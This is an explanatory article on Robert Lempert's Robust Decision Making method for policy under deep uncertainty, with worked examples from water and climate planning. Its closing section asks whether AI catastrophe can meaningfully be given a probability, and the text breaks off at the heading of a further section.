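# Robert Lempert on decisions under deep uncertainty, AI and long-term risk

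## Who Robert Lempert is and why he objects to planning by prediction

Robert J. Lempert is a physicist and policy analyst at RAND, a nonprofit research institution in Santa Monica, California. He and his colleagues developed Robust Decision Making (RDM), a way of choosing policies when nobody can agree on the odds of different futures. Analysts using RDM test each candidate strategy in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures and look for one that does acceptably well in most of them. Lempert built and tested the method mainly on climate and water policy. He has written little about artificial intelligence, but his arguments are also relevant there, because experts disagree about whether anyone can put a meaningful probability on catastrophe.

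Robert Lempert's RAND staff profile lists a degree in physics and political science from Stanford, then a master's in applied physics and science policy and a doctorate in applied physics from Harvard. For many years he directed RAND's Pardee Center, which develops methods for long-range policy. He was the first president of the Society for Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty and a coordinating lead author for the Sixth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. RAND files 92 of his publications under climate change and 86 under Robust Decision Making, and AI is not among his ten most common topics.

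Lempert contributed to the IPCC, which shared the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize with Al Gore, as the sustainability news site Trellis correctly reports in *Robert Lempert*. At least one web page wrongly calls him a Nobel Prize winner.

Lempert's double degree matters for his later work. In Scientia's *Dr Robert Lempert* (2018), a profile that quotes him at length, he recalled how alien the elegant and precise models of physics had seemed to political science. When he reached RAND in the mid-1980s, the builders of large military simulations were still arguing with colleagues who doubted that the simulations were useful. He gives an example from the Falklands war of 1982. While the British fleet was sailing south, the sceptics asked the modellers how the battle would go, pointing out that everyone knew in detail which forces each side had and that there was a month to run the models. The modellers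 declined to answer, saying their models were only for "insight". Lempert comments that it wasn't entirely clear what that meant, and much of his later work is an attempt to give it a meaning.

### Deep uncertainty

A fair die has six faces, each with a one-in-six chance, so people agree on the odds even though nobody can predict the next throw. An insurer who covers houses against fire can't rely on that kind of symmetry, but can set a premium from the frequency of past fires in records of many houses over many years. The estimate may be badly off for any one house and still hold up across the whole portfolio.

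Terrorism insurance is a case where prediction from past frequencies stops working. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, recount that insurers dropped terrorism cover for commercial property after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Very large attacks are too rare to give a usable frequency. The cost to taxpayers also depended on how generously a future Congress would compensate uninsured owners, for which no frequency table exists.

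Lempert calls this condition deep uncertainty. The definition in Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, has three parts, any of which may be present. The decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on:

- the models that connect actions to results,
- the probabilities of the inputs to those models, and how the inputs depend on one another,
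- the values by which to rank the outcomes.

The words "cannot agree" mean that uncertainty can be deep even when two experts are each quite sure of their own odds, if those odds conflict and they have to decide together. The third part differs in kind from the other two, because more data cannot settle how much weight the welfare of people in 2100 should get against the cost of energy today. It also makes the definition very broad. Most contested public decisions would qualify on values alone, so it is usually more useful to ask how deep the uncertainty in a given problem goes and whether it changes the choice.

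### Predict-then-act

Lempert's target is the usual order of analysis, which he and his co-authors call predict-then-act. The analyst first works out how likely the various futures are, from data where there are data and otherwise by asking experts for their "subjective probabilities". Then the analyst ranks the available policies against those likelihoods. The standard rule for the ranking is expected value:

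Expected value of a policy = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Each p is the probability of one future, and the probabilities add up to 1. Each v is how good the policy's result would be in that future. The rule is to choose the policy with the highest total.

In 2005 Lempert wrote a popular account of the problem, *Shaping the Future*, for Scientific American with Steven Popper, an economist at RAND, and Steve Bankes, a computer scientist there. They give the example of a harm of $1,000 with a 50-50 chance of occurring, which is worth paying up to $500, half of the possible loss, to remove. They accept this arithmetic and say the method works well for leaded petrol. Scientists do not know exactly how many children it harms, but the benefit of removing the lead is so much larger than the cost that no plausible figure would change the conclusion.

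Problems arise when the options have nearly the same expected cost. Suppose the safeguard costs $450. An analyst who puts the chance of harm at 50 percent will buy it, but one who puts it at 40 percent will not, because the expected loss is then only $400. Over several decades, the size of the harm and the price of the safeguard are also uncertain, and the three authors argue that in such cases small disagreements over the odds can make a huge difference to the recommended policy.

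### What goes wrong with it

Lempert complains that a best estimate makes people too sure of themselves. The 2004 essay uses the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's phrase "fallacy of misplaced concreteness" for the habit of treating any probability distribution as a true reading of how likely events are. Experts also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Michael Schlesinger, who co-wrote the essay, and a colleague estimated climate sensitivity (how strongly the planet warms in response to greenhouse gases) from temperature records going back to 1856, and they got a much wider range than the IPCC's.

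The terrorism case has a cruder version of the same fault. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew the federal guarantee that had brought insurers back into the market. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had no way to represent uncertainty about whether future Congresses would compensate uninsured owners, so they assumed none would and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues say almost any other assumption would have reversed that conclusion. They also say their project contributed significantly to the debate. That claim deserves some caution because they are assessing their own work, but their point about the assumption doesn't depend on it.

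A second complaint is that a plan tuned to one future can do badly in others. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water provider in Southern California, drew up a 25-year plan without considering climate change. RAND researchers later tested the plan against 200 sets of assumptions about climate, water use and the agency's ability to carry it out. In about 120 of them, the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the best estimate. The plan therefore depended on conditions the agency had no particular reason to count on. The result does not mean the plan had a 60 percent chance of failing, because the 200 cases were assumptions to test, not a forecast.

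Planning by prediction also affects politics, because when the choice of policy depends on a forecast, the easiest way to oppose the policy is to attack the forecast. People also tend to believe whichever forecast supports the policy they already wanted, and the 2004 essay cites research on environmental assessment to support this. Popper, Lempert and Bankes point to *The Limits to Growth*, a report of the early 1970s that used a computer model to predict that the world would soon run out of natural resources unless it acted at once. They think the model showed some important things about growth and scarcity, but that presenting its output as a forecast damaged the credibility of the whole research programme behind it.

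RAND's introductory page on the field, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, goes further and blames predict-then-act for hubris among experts and distrust among the public. This claim is much harder to establish. Public trust in experts has many causes, and the examples above show bad forecasts and stalled arguments, not that the method of analysis made people distrustful.

Lempert's co-authors encountered a serious objection to this view inside the IPCC. The panel had published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse-gas emissions and declined to say how likely any of them was. Some contributors wanted the next report to include probabilities. They argued that decision-makers need them, and that politicians will make up their own if experts don't provide any. This is a fair point, because anyone who spends money on flood walls is acting as if floods were likely enough to justify the expense,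 whether or not the report gives a number.

Lempert and colleagues still use probabilities, but they distinguish using a probability to state a fact about the world, which is supposed to have one right answer, from using it to summarise what a choice depends on. In their example of the second use, policy A beats policy B under any distribution that puts more weight on climate sensitivities above 3.5 °C than below. People who would never agree on a full distribution may be able to agree on whether sensitivity is more likely to be above or below 3.5 °C, and if they can't, they at least know what they disagree about.

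They also concede that someone still has to choose the models, the ranges and the strategies to test, and that their approach is in many respects more subjective than the one they criticise. Predict-then-act needs less computing, and they think it is probably more useful where science can set firm bounds on a problem or where there are few ways to hedge against several dangers at once. So their objection is narrower than the slogans suggest. It concerns where the probabilities come from when the evidence is thin, and what people do with them afterwards. It does not show that maximising expected value is irrational for someone who has good probabilities.

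### From the early 1990s to the 2002 paper

Lempert and Popper trace RDM to work at RAND in the early 1990s, when each was stuck on a different problem. Lempert was studying climate change, and Popper was studying the transition of eastern Europe's communist societies to market economies. Both systems were moving away from anything in the historical record. Bankes was asking how an imperfect model could inform decisions about the next war when the available evidence came from previous ones.

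Bankes supplied the missing method, which he called exploratory modelling. The analyst uses a model to work out what would follow from each of a great many sets of assumptions, without treating any one set as the real one, rather than to predict what will happen. Lempert told Scientia that his ideas took shape at a 1991 meeting at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, where he realised he could make progress without best estimates because computers could stress-test a million different assumptions. This approach depends on plentiful computing power. The standard methods date from the 1950s and 1960s, when analysts could calculate little more than a single answer from a single best estimate.

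Lempert (2002) presented the idea to a general scientific audience in *A New Decision Sciences for Complex Systems*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He argued that models of complex systems contain plenty of useful information, but often in a form that traditional decision analysis cannot use. Such analysis requires a probability for each outcome, and a model of how new technologies spread through an economy, for example, may give wildly different outcomes under different reasonable assumptions.

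He proposed a method called Computer-Assisted Reasoning, in which an analyst reasons inductively from large ensembles of computer runs. Each run combines one strategy with one complete set of assumptions and yields one result. A single run is of little use, because its assumptions are almost certainly wrong somewhere. Across thousands of runs, an analyst can look for regularities, such as one strategy beating another whenever clean technology becomes cheap quickly. Such a comparison can hold even when the analyst knows little about which run is closest to the truth. Lempert tried the approach on climate policy, particularly on what role technology policies should play in a plan for cutting emissions that adapts over time. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, his 2003 book with Popper and Bankes, developed the method at length.

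### The wider field

Other groups were working on the same problem, many of them in the Netherlands, where planners have to decide on flood defences decades before they know how far the sea will rise. Researchers from RAND, the Dutch water institute Deltares, Delft University of Technology, the World Bank and elsewhere later founded the society that had Lempert as its first president. Their methods are together called Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU).

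The field's standard survey is Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, a volume of some 400 pages that Popper co-edited. Its cautionary tale is the Channel Tunnel. Most forecasts of passenger numbers left out budget airlines and the price cuts that ferry companies would make in response, and twenty years after opening in 1994 the tunnel was still short of the predicted traffic. The book presents five approaches:

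- Robust Decision Making, which stress-tests strategies over many computed futures to find where they fail.
- Dynamic Adaptive Planning, in which planners put a first plan into effect and fix in advance what they will monitor and which readings will make them change course.
- Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, which maps the order in which policies could follow one another, and the point at which each would stop being good enough.
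- Info-Gap Decision Theory, which asks how wrong the best available estimate could be before a given choice gave unacceptable results.
- Engineering Options Analysis, which puts a money value on flexibility, such as foundations strong enough to take another storey later.

Of these methods, RDM focuses most on searching a large space of futures for a plan's weak points. The two "dynamic" methods focus more on timing, and analysts can combine them with RDM. The book also acknowledges that these methods take time and money. They are usually worth it when the uncertainty is deep, the decision-makers have real freedom to design their policy, and the system is too complicated for experts to connect a policy with its results by intuition. If the uncertainties are well understood or there is little left to choose, the old approach works nearly as well.

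The IPCC has moved some way towards Lempert's position since the argument over its scenarios. Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues write in *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) that the panel has drawn increasingly on DMDU ideas over twenty-five years to include findings that matter for policy but in which scientists have lower confidence. Lempert has been an IPCC author, so this is partly an insider's history.

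### What he now asks of experts

In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) applies the argument to expert advice in general. The Great Acceleration is the period since about 1950, in which human activity and its effects on the planet have grown at an unprecedented rate. Lempert holds that some transformation of society is now inevitable, and that in such conditions advice based on predictions can undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions. He wants experts to use several models at once, expect to learn as they go, and look for robust solutions together with the people who will have to live with them.

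In *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?*, an essay for the magazine Zócalo, Lempert (2025) makes the same case to general readers. He argues that society needs experts more than before, because unaided intuition will fail in unfamiliar conditions, but that the experts will be surprised like everyone else. He proposes that they stop trying to predict the future and instead help find policies that turn out well whatever happens.

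That last phrase, taken literally, overstates what RDM can do. Popper, Lempert and Bankes wrote in Scientific American twenty years earlier that no strategy is completely immune to uncertainty, and their own preferred plan for sustainable development did poorly in futures where technological innovation was extremely expensive. The analysis described in the 2004 essay was also supposed to end by showing decision-makers which dangers their chosen policy would leave them exposed to.

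## How Robust Decision Making tests a strategy

An RDM analysis starts with a proposed plan. Analysts look for the conditions that would make it fail, then for changes that would protect it. This reverses the order of predict-then-act. In one such analysis, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency's water plan did badly in about 120 of 200 simulated futures.

### From a plan to a better plan

The work begins with the people who have a stake in the decision. Together with the analysts they draw up four lists, which RAND labels XLRM:

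- X is the uncertainties outside the decision-makers' control. For Inland Empire these included the future climate, the price of imported water and the spread of water-saving technology.
- L is the policy levers, such as recycling more waste water or storing water in wet years.
- R is the relationships that connect actions and uncertainties with results, usually in the form of a computer model.
- M is the measures of success. The agency looked at the total cost of its water supply up to 2030.

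Next, the analysts run the plan through many futures, each a complete set of assumptions about X. They choose varied futures to find the plan's weak points. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, his chapter in the field's standard survey, Lempert (2019) traces this idea to engineering and finance, where testers stress a system until it breaks.

The third step is to find out what the failures have in common. In the Inland Empire, high costs came from three things happening together: rainfall fell by at least 10 percent, the amount of rain soaking into the aquifers fell by at least 3 percent, and climate change hit imported supplies harder than expected. If any one was missing, the plan generally worked.

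The next step is to compare the trade-offs between strategies. Lempert and colleagues compared the original plan with versions that added new projects immediately and versions that added them only if needed. In the versions that waited, the agency would check the gap between projected supply and demand every five years and act if it grew too large. The gap is a signpost, a quantity monitored to learn which kind of future is developing, and the size of gap that prompts action is the trigger. Adding only these checks to the original plan cut the high-cost cases from about 120 to about 30. Adding every proposed project immediately would have removed nearly all of them but been much harder to carry out.

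The last step is to revise the plan and repeat the analysis. Stakeholders can change the goals and the futures as well as the plan. Inland Empire chose the adaptive version with some extra recycling and wet-year storage, which left 25 high-cost cases. According to Lempert and colleagues, the plan won support even from ratepayers who doubted climate change. That is plausible, since nobody had to accept a climate forecast to see the weak point. But the drop from 120 to 25 is a count of model runs, so its reliability depends on how accurate the model is.

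### Regret

Raw results can be a poor guide to a strategy's quality, because some futures are bad whatever anyone does. RDM analysts therefore often use regret, which measures how much a strategy loses by not being the best choice for the future that arrives:

Regret of strategy s in future f = (best result of any strategy in f) − (result of s in f)

Here is an invented example with three strategies and three futures. Each cell gives the payoff, with the regret in brackets.

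| Strategy | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 (0) | 60 (10) | 0 (60) | 60 |
| B | 80 (20) | 70 (0) | 50 (10) | 20 |
| C | 40 (60) | 50 (20) | 60 (0) | 60 |

If an analyst assumes future 1 will happen, they will recommend A. But A earns nothing in future 3, while B is never more than 20 short of the best available result. Someone who thinks future 1 has more than a 60 percent chance, and that futures 2 and 3 are equally likely, should still prefer A on expected value. People arguing about A and B can use the table to see which belief their argument depends on, though it doesn't prove that B is right.

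Choosing the strategy with the smallest worst regret is an old rule from the statistician Leonard Savage. Lempert says RDM more often uses a "domain criterion", which favours the strategy that does acceptably well in the most futures. If "acceptable" means a regret of 20 or less, B passes in all three futures and the other strategies pass in two each. If it means 10 or less, A and B tie. Lempert accepts that different rules can rank the same strategies differently and that no rule is best everywhere, so the participants must choose one when they frame the problem.

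Regret also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose we add a strategy D that pays 160 in future 1 and nothing otherwise. B's regret in future 1 rises to 80, and A now has the smallest worst regret, at 60, even though the payoffs of A and B are the same as before. This is a weakness of Savage's rule and a good reason to look at the whole table before trusting a single score.

### Scenario discovery

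Anyone can see where A fails when there are only three futures, but analysts need an algorithm to search thousands of futures with dozens of uncertain inputs. Lempert and Benjamin Bryant, then his doctoral student, developed this step and called it scenario discovery. A "scenario" here describes the conditions under which a plan fails, such as "growth above 3 percent and fuel efficiency below 40 miles per gallon". Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, calls the region these conditions define a "box", because each condition limits one input.

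The usual algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. It starts with a box containing every run. At each pass it peels a thin slice off one side, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest concentration of failures inside. After many passes it tries "pasting" small slices back on, in case the peeling went too far. The analyst then picks a box from the series, using three measures:

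- Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the box.
- Density is the share of runs inside the box that are failures.
- Interpretability is how easily people can grasp the result, which gets worse with every extra box or condition.

Suppose a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 runs, and a box of 180 runs contains 150 of those failures. The box's coverage is 150/200, or 75 percent, and its density is 150/180, or 83 percent. A smaller box would usually raise the density and lower the coverage. As with Inland Empire's 120 cases, neither figure is a real-world probability.

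Bryant and Lempert's case study examined a proposed American rule called 25 x 25. The rule would have required a quarter of the country's electricity and motor fuel to come from renewable sources by 2025, according to RAND's *Improving Cost-Effectiveness and Mitigating Risks of Renewable Energy Requirements* (2008). The uncertain inputs included the total supply of biomass, the yield of fuel from plant cellulose, and how strongly demand responds to price. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for an open-source toolkit, repeats the search with Bryant and Lempert's settings. Of 882 runs, 89 were of interest. The first box held 45 runs, all of them of interest, so its density was 100 percent but its coverage was only 51 percent. It also needed limits on six inputs, which would be hard to explain at a public meeting.

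PRIM can also mistake noise for a pattern. Bryant and Lempert therefore used a significance test on each limit to estimate how easily chance could have produced the same improvement. They also checked whether repeated searches found the same inputs. The slides for *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) list such results for the biofuel inputs. The backstop price of biomass, roughly what extra biomass costs once the ordinary supply runs out, appeared in every repeat that aimed for the same density and in 70 percent of those that aimed for the same coverage. For the response of demand to price, the figures were 80 and 50 percent. These results justify more confidence in the condition on biomass price than in the one on demand response.

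### A hundred-year plan with a safety valve

Once analysts know where a plan fails, they can try to add a response to that failure to the plan. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) did this in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, which asked what governments should do over the next ten years so that a century of economic growth doesn't ruin the environment. They used a small model called Wonderland, which tracks the economy, population and environment of a rich North and a poor South. In the model, pollution does no lasting damage until it crosses a threshold that nobody can see in advance. They chose Wonderland over more detailed models because those could not produce a wide enough range of futures.

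They scored each future on four measures. Each measure covered either the North alone or the whole world, and counted either income and lifespan alone or the environment as well. On their scale, one percentage point of regret is roughly the difference between the twentieth century as it happened and a hundred years like the 1930s and 1940s.

The first candidates were 16 fixed policies, most of which sped up "decoupling", the rate at which pollution per unit of output falls, by a set amount. A slight speed-up looked excellent on a measure that counted only the North's income and lifespan. On the measure that included the whole world and the environment, it failed badly in futures where growth outran decoupling. A crash programme did well in those futures but wasted money in the ones where the problem would have been solved without it. Each of the 16 policies had very high regret in some futures.

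So the next strategy replaced the fixed effort with a target. Decoupling had to keep pace with economic growth by 2010, and governments would adjust their policies every year to meet that target. This strategy did better, but a computer search for its worst case found a future in which cutting pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as it had historically. Sticking to the target in that future wrecked the South's economy.

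Their third design, called Safety Valve, kept the target but capped the annual cost at 1 percent of GDP in each region. If the cost passed the cap, governments would relax the target. Annual cost is the signpost, and 1 percent of GDP is the trigger. Safety Valve's regret exceeded two percentage points in only 51 of 2,278 futures. In the worst of these, the cap kept pollution control so weak that epidemics spread across the South.

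Is that good enough? The authors did not try to estimate the probability of the 51 bad futures. They worked out how likely those futures would have to be before a rival policy, with looser targets but no cost cap, became the better bet. For each policy they calculated:

Expected regret = (2,227 × S + φ × 51 × F) ÷ (2,227 + φ × 51)

S is the policy's average regret in the 2,227 futures where Safety Valve does well, and F is its average regret in the 51 where Safety Valve fails. φ is how many times more likely each of those 51 futures is than each of the 2,227. The rival policy does better than Safety Valve once φ reaches nearly 10.

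"Ten times likelier" is a less demanding condition than it sounds. With φ at 10, the 51 bad futures together have a probability of about 19 percent, so anyone who sees a one-in-five chance of that kind of disaster should prefer the rival. The figure also depends on the chosen input ranges and sampling method.

They also asked a panel of RAND colleagues to think of surprises that might defeat Safety Valve. The panel suggested a technological leap, a global epidemic, and a generation that lives in virtual worlds and does not care about nature. None of these surprises weakened the case for the policy much. Lempert and colleagues presented the work as a demonstration of the method and made no recommendations on sustainable development, which seems right given how little detail Wonderland contains.

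### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

The worked example in Lempert's 2019 chapter has more realistic triggers. It comes from a study he published with David Robalino in 2000, and he still used it to explain RDM in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025). Robalino and Lempert asked whether a carbon tax is enough to cut emissions or whether governments should also subsidise clean technology. Economists disagree about this partly because they disagree about how new technology spreads. Robalino and Lempert built a model in which many simulated businesses choose between energy technologies and learn about them from one another. They ran it through 1,611 futures. All of them reproduced the history of 1950 to 2000, but their emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

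Both policies had rules for when and how they would change. The tax would rise at a fixed annual rate, but no faster than the estimated damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, and it would fall back to its starting level in a recession. The subsidy would end for good once the technology's market share passed a set level. It would also end if the share was still below a minimum after a set number of years. The signposts are therefore economic growth, estimated climate damage and market share, all of which governments already track.

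The tax alone and the combination of tax and subsidies both did better than subsidies alone or doing nothing. The tax alone did better than the combination when climate damage was low or when new technology spread easily without help. In all other cases the combination did better, and by a larger margin. Lempert concludes that the combination is the more robust choice for anyone even modestly worried about slow adoption or serious damage.

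The patterns behind this conclusion came from only six of the model's 30 uncertain inputs. While writing the paper, the researchers used a search algorithm to look for counter-examples among the other inputs, and it found no plausible ones. They left open the political question of whether later legislatures would keep to the rules, which matters for every adaptive plan. A government might well keep a failed subsidy going because the firms that receive it have political allies.

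### The Colorado River

The largest test described in the chapters on RDM is the Colorado River Basin Study of 2012. The river supplies water to nearly 40 million people in seven American states, and a 1922 compact divides that water between an Upper and a Lower Basin. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages the river with the states, had RAND try RDM in a pilot, then adopted it for the full study. The analysts combined many possible sequences of river flow with six levels of demand and two sets of operating rules, which gave 23,508 futures. They simulated these month by month to 2060 in the bureau's planning model.

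Under existing management, the system missed its goals in many of the futures tested. The Lower Basin was vulnerable if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and flow averaged less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. (An acre-foot is the water needed to cover an acre one foot deep.) Similar conditions had already occurred in the historical record, so planners could take them seriously without believing any climate model.

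The states and other stakeholders then assembled four packages from up to 40 possible measures, including desalination, wastewater reuse and conservation. The signposts were the levels of the two main reservoirs, Lake Mead and Lake Powell, and the river's flow over the previous five years. When these dropped below their triggers, the simulated manager started the next measure on the list.

Evan Bloom of RAND later tested how sensitive the triggers should be. Existing management missed the goals in 54 percent of the futures tested. The study's own triggers reduced this only to 48 percent, while a more aggressive set reduced it to 19 percent. Building everything at once did best, at 11 percent, but overspent heavily in wet futures. Most of the benefit of signposts therefore depended on acting early.

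Bloom also looked at how fast a planner could learn. He imagined one who in 2012 gave a 25 percent chance to a severe decline in the river's flow and a 50 percent chance to a milder one. In a simulated future where the severe decline was happening, the planner had ruled out a stable river by 2040, but after nearly thirty years of observation still couldn't be sure which decline it was. An adaptive plan works only if the signpost changes early enough to leave time to build the response, which can be difficult for large waterworks.

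After the study, the basin's managers went on to develop the measures that carried little regret across the packages. Bloom's analysis suggests that if the chance of a severe decline is about 30 percent or more, none of the packages is likely to be enough, and the basin would need bigger changes such as water markets or new pricing.

### Does it lead to better decisions?

There is good evidence that agencies can use RDM and that it sometimes changes their plans. There is much less evidence that it leaves them better off than another method would. Lempert himself writes that evaluation is crucial to decision support and that RDM needs much more of it.

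Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, used behavioural experiments and interviews with decision-makers to assess the products of scenario discovery. Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several competing goals, and compared scenarios with forecasts as aids to that decision. Lempert co-wrote both papers. Such experiments can show how people respond to information on a screen, but a water plan made today may not face its real test for thirty years, and nobody can manage the Colorado River over the same years using a forecast instead and compare the results.

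Computing is often the smallest obstacle to using RDM. Many analyses run on a laptop, though the most demanding ones need thousands of runs to optimise a plan in each of thousands of futures. Building the model is usually a bigger obstacle, and Lempert says its cost puts RDM out of reach for many decision-makers. The software takes study and practice. Staff and stakeholders also have to attend workshops, often more than once, because the method depends on revising the problem as people learn.

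Lempert wants researchers to develop an "RDM-lite" that uses quickly built models, with experts and local participants supplying much of the content. An agency that already has a detailed model can also save effort by running a simpler approximation of it. Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, describes a stress test of the Sacramento region's transport plan in which analysts fitted a simple model to the results of the region's own travel model and ran the simple one instead. However, a simple model may leave out a connection that would make the plan fail.

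## Whether AI catastrophe should be given a probability

Lempert doesn't appear to have published an estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is, or a view on whether anyone should make one. His writing on AI, which includes an account of a workshop, is mostly about futures that people would want. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which he wrote with eighteen others, comes closest but gives no figure for AI. His general argument against best-estimate probabilities extends quite naturally to AI, but mostly other people have applied it there.

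### Six hazards compared

The US Department of Homeland Security commissioned the assessment because a 2022 law required one. Lempert was one of seven people working on its crosscutting themes, while Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop handled AI. The AI findings are therefore not his alone. Neither is the chapter on method, although its stress tests and its use of deep uncertainty resemble his earlier work. The team reached these findings:

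| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | An impact big enough for global devastation about every 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observation |
| Supervolcano | A supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear that they occur, less clear when, where and with what global effects |
| Climate change | Less than 1 percent for warming above 4 °C | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades and tipping points |
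| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80 percent | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Pandemic | No overall figure | Strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase, little on laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |
| AI | Deeply uncertain, and dependent on human decisions | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

The law asked for likelihoods wherever they were feasible and credible, so Willis and colleagues explain why they left some out. Because AI has never caused a global catastrophe, there is no past frequency to use. The usual substitute is structured questioning of experts, but the team thought even that would probably be inadequate for a risk this new. They expected to have low confidence in a probability from any source for the foreseeable future.

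They also didn't want to rank the hazards by multiplying probability by harm. The asteroid figure comes from geology and telescopes, while any AI figure would come largely from opinion, so a single ranking would be more misleading than useful. Instead they described each hazard as a chain of events, to show which links scientists understand and where people could intervene. They warn in a footnote that low confidence is not the same as low probability, a caution that applies to the last row of the table.

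The team could not avoid likelihoods entirely, though. They conclude that global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next decade, which is a judgement about probability without numbers. They also list a pause in AI development as a possible response, and whether a pause is worthwhile depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is without one.

### The case against a single number

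People who work on AI risk often compare estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Lempert's general argument suggests distrusting these figures, because nobody has a track record of getting them right.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasts of the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Lempert was not an author of this RAND report, most of which language models drafted under the direction of four human authors. The four had no resolved forecasts to check because AGI had not arrived. They cite an older analysis of 95 predictions about AI, in which experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or those in predictions that had already failed.

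Catastrophe is harder to forecast than AGI. A forecast of AGI in 2033 can eventually be checked, but a forecaster who gives catastrophe a 5 percent chance and then sees none learns almost nothing about whether the estimate was right. Past frequencies don't help either. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers the obvious comparisons, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of them bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

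The models are also disputed. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 model, Biological Anchors, estimates when developers will have enough computing power to match a reference point such as the human brain, but estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by orders of magnitude. According to Sarma and colleagues, independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models or test them under other assumptions.

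Experts disagree widely even on narrower questions. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of hard math problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 percent or less. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and AI specialists spent months discussing AI risk in a tournament and still disagreed substantially at the end. A member of another RAND team wrote in Scientific American that forecasters often put the chance of extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent. That team doubted such figures were much use to policymakers.

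Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, compares estimating the chance of AI catastrophe to estimating the chance of rolling a star on a die when you have seen only three of its sides. One has a star and two are blank, so the chance could be anything from one in six to four in six. "One in three" would be a sensible guess, but it hides how much of the die is unknown. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants risk analysts to use other tools for uncertainty as well as probabilities. The research group Convergence Analysis comes still closer to Lempert in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, arguing that neither AI expertise nor forecasting skill yields reliable predictions about AI, so planners should also compare strategies across scenarios.

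### How likely is too likely?

RDM analysts bring probabilities in late, by asking how likely a bad future must be before another strategy becomes the better choice.

Take strategies A and B from the payoff table, and suppose that only futures 1 and 3 are possible. A pays 100 in future 1 and nothing in future 3, while B pays 80 and 50. If q is the probability of future 3:

Expected value of A = 100(1 − q) + 0q

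Expected value of B = 80(1 − q) + 50q

A is better when 20(1 − q) > 50q, or when q is below 2/7 (about 29 percent). If one person gives future 3 a probability of 1 percent and another gives it 3 percent, they don't need to settle the difference, because both should choose A.

Now make future 3 a catastrophe under A. The same calculation gives a much lower threshold:

| A's payoff in future 3 | A is better only if future 3 is less likely than |
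|---|---|
| 0 | 29 percent |
| −1,000 | 1.9 percent |
| −10,000 | 0.2 percent |

With a payoff of −1,000, the person at 1 percent should still choose A, but the person at 3 percent should switch to B. The worse the catastrophe, the smaller the probabilities on which the choice depends, and small probabilities are the hardest to check. If no catastrophe happens, that outcome favours the 1 percent estimate by a ratio of only 1.02 to 1, because one person thought it 99 percent likely and the other 97 percent. An insurer with a thousand houses could soon tell the two rates apart, because they would mean about 10 fires or about 30, but for AI there is only one world to observe.

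Even the choice of averaging method can move an estimate across the threshold. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest held by the philanthropic Future Fund, Bates calculated a risk of catastrophe of about 1.6 percent. The fund had treated estimates of 7 or 35 percent as major changes of opinion. Bates argued that ordinary averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. For example, the ordinary average of 0.1 and 10 percent is about 5 percent, but their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1 percent. These fall on opposite sides of a 1.9 percent threshold, so the choice of average changes which strategy is recommended. The ordinary average is the right one for calculating expected value if the figures are one person's equally weighted guesses at the true chance, but there is no generally accepted rule for combining figures from two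 experts who disagree.

The example also assumes that B avoids the catastrophe completely. A real policy would at best make catastrophe less likely, so its value depends on the size of the reduction. If the loss from a pause is 20 and the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, the pause is worthwhile only if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points. Someone whose p(doom) is 50 percent should therefore reject the pause if they think it would cut the risk by only one point, while someone at 3 percent should accept it if they think it would remove the risk entirely. Sarma and colleagues make the related point that a decision-maker who is told an event has a 20 percent chance learns little about whether any particular action would change that chance.

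### The case for giving a number

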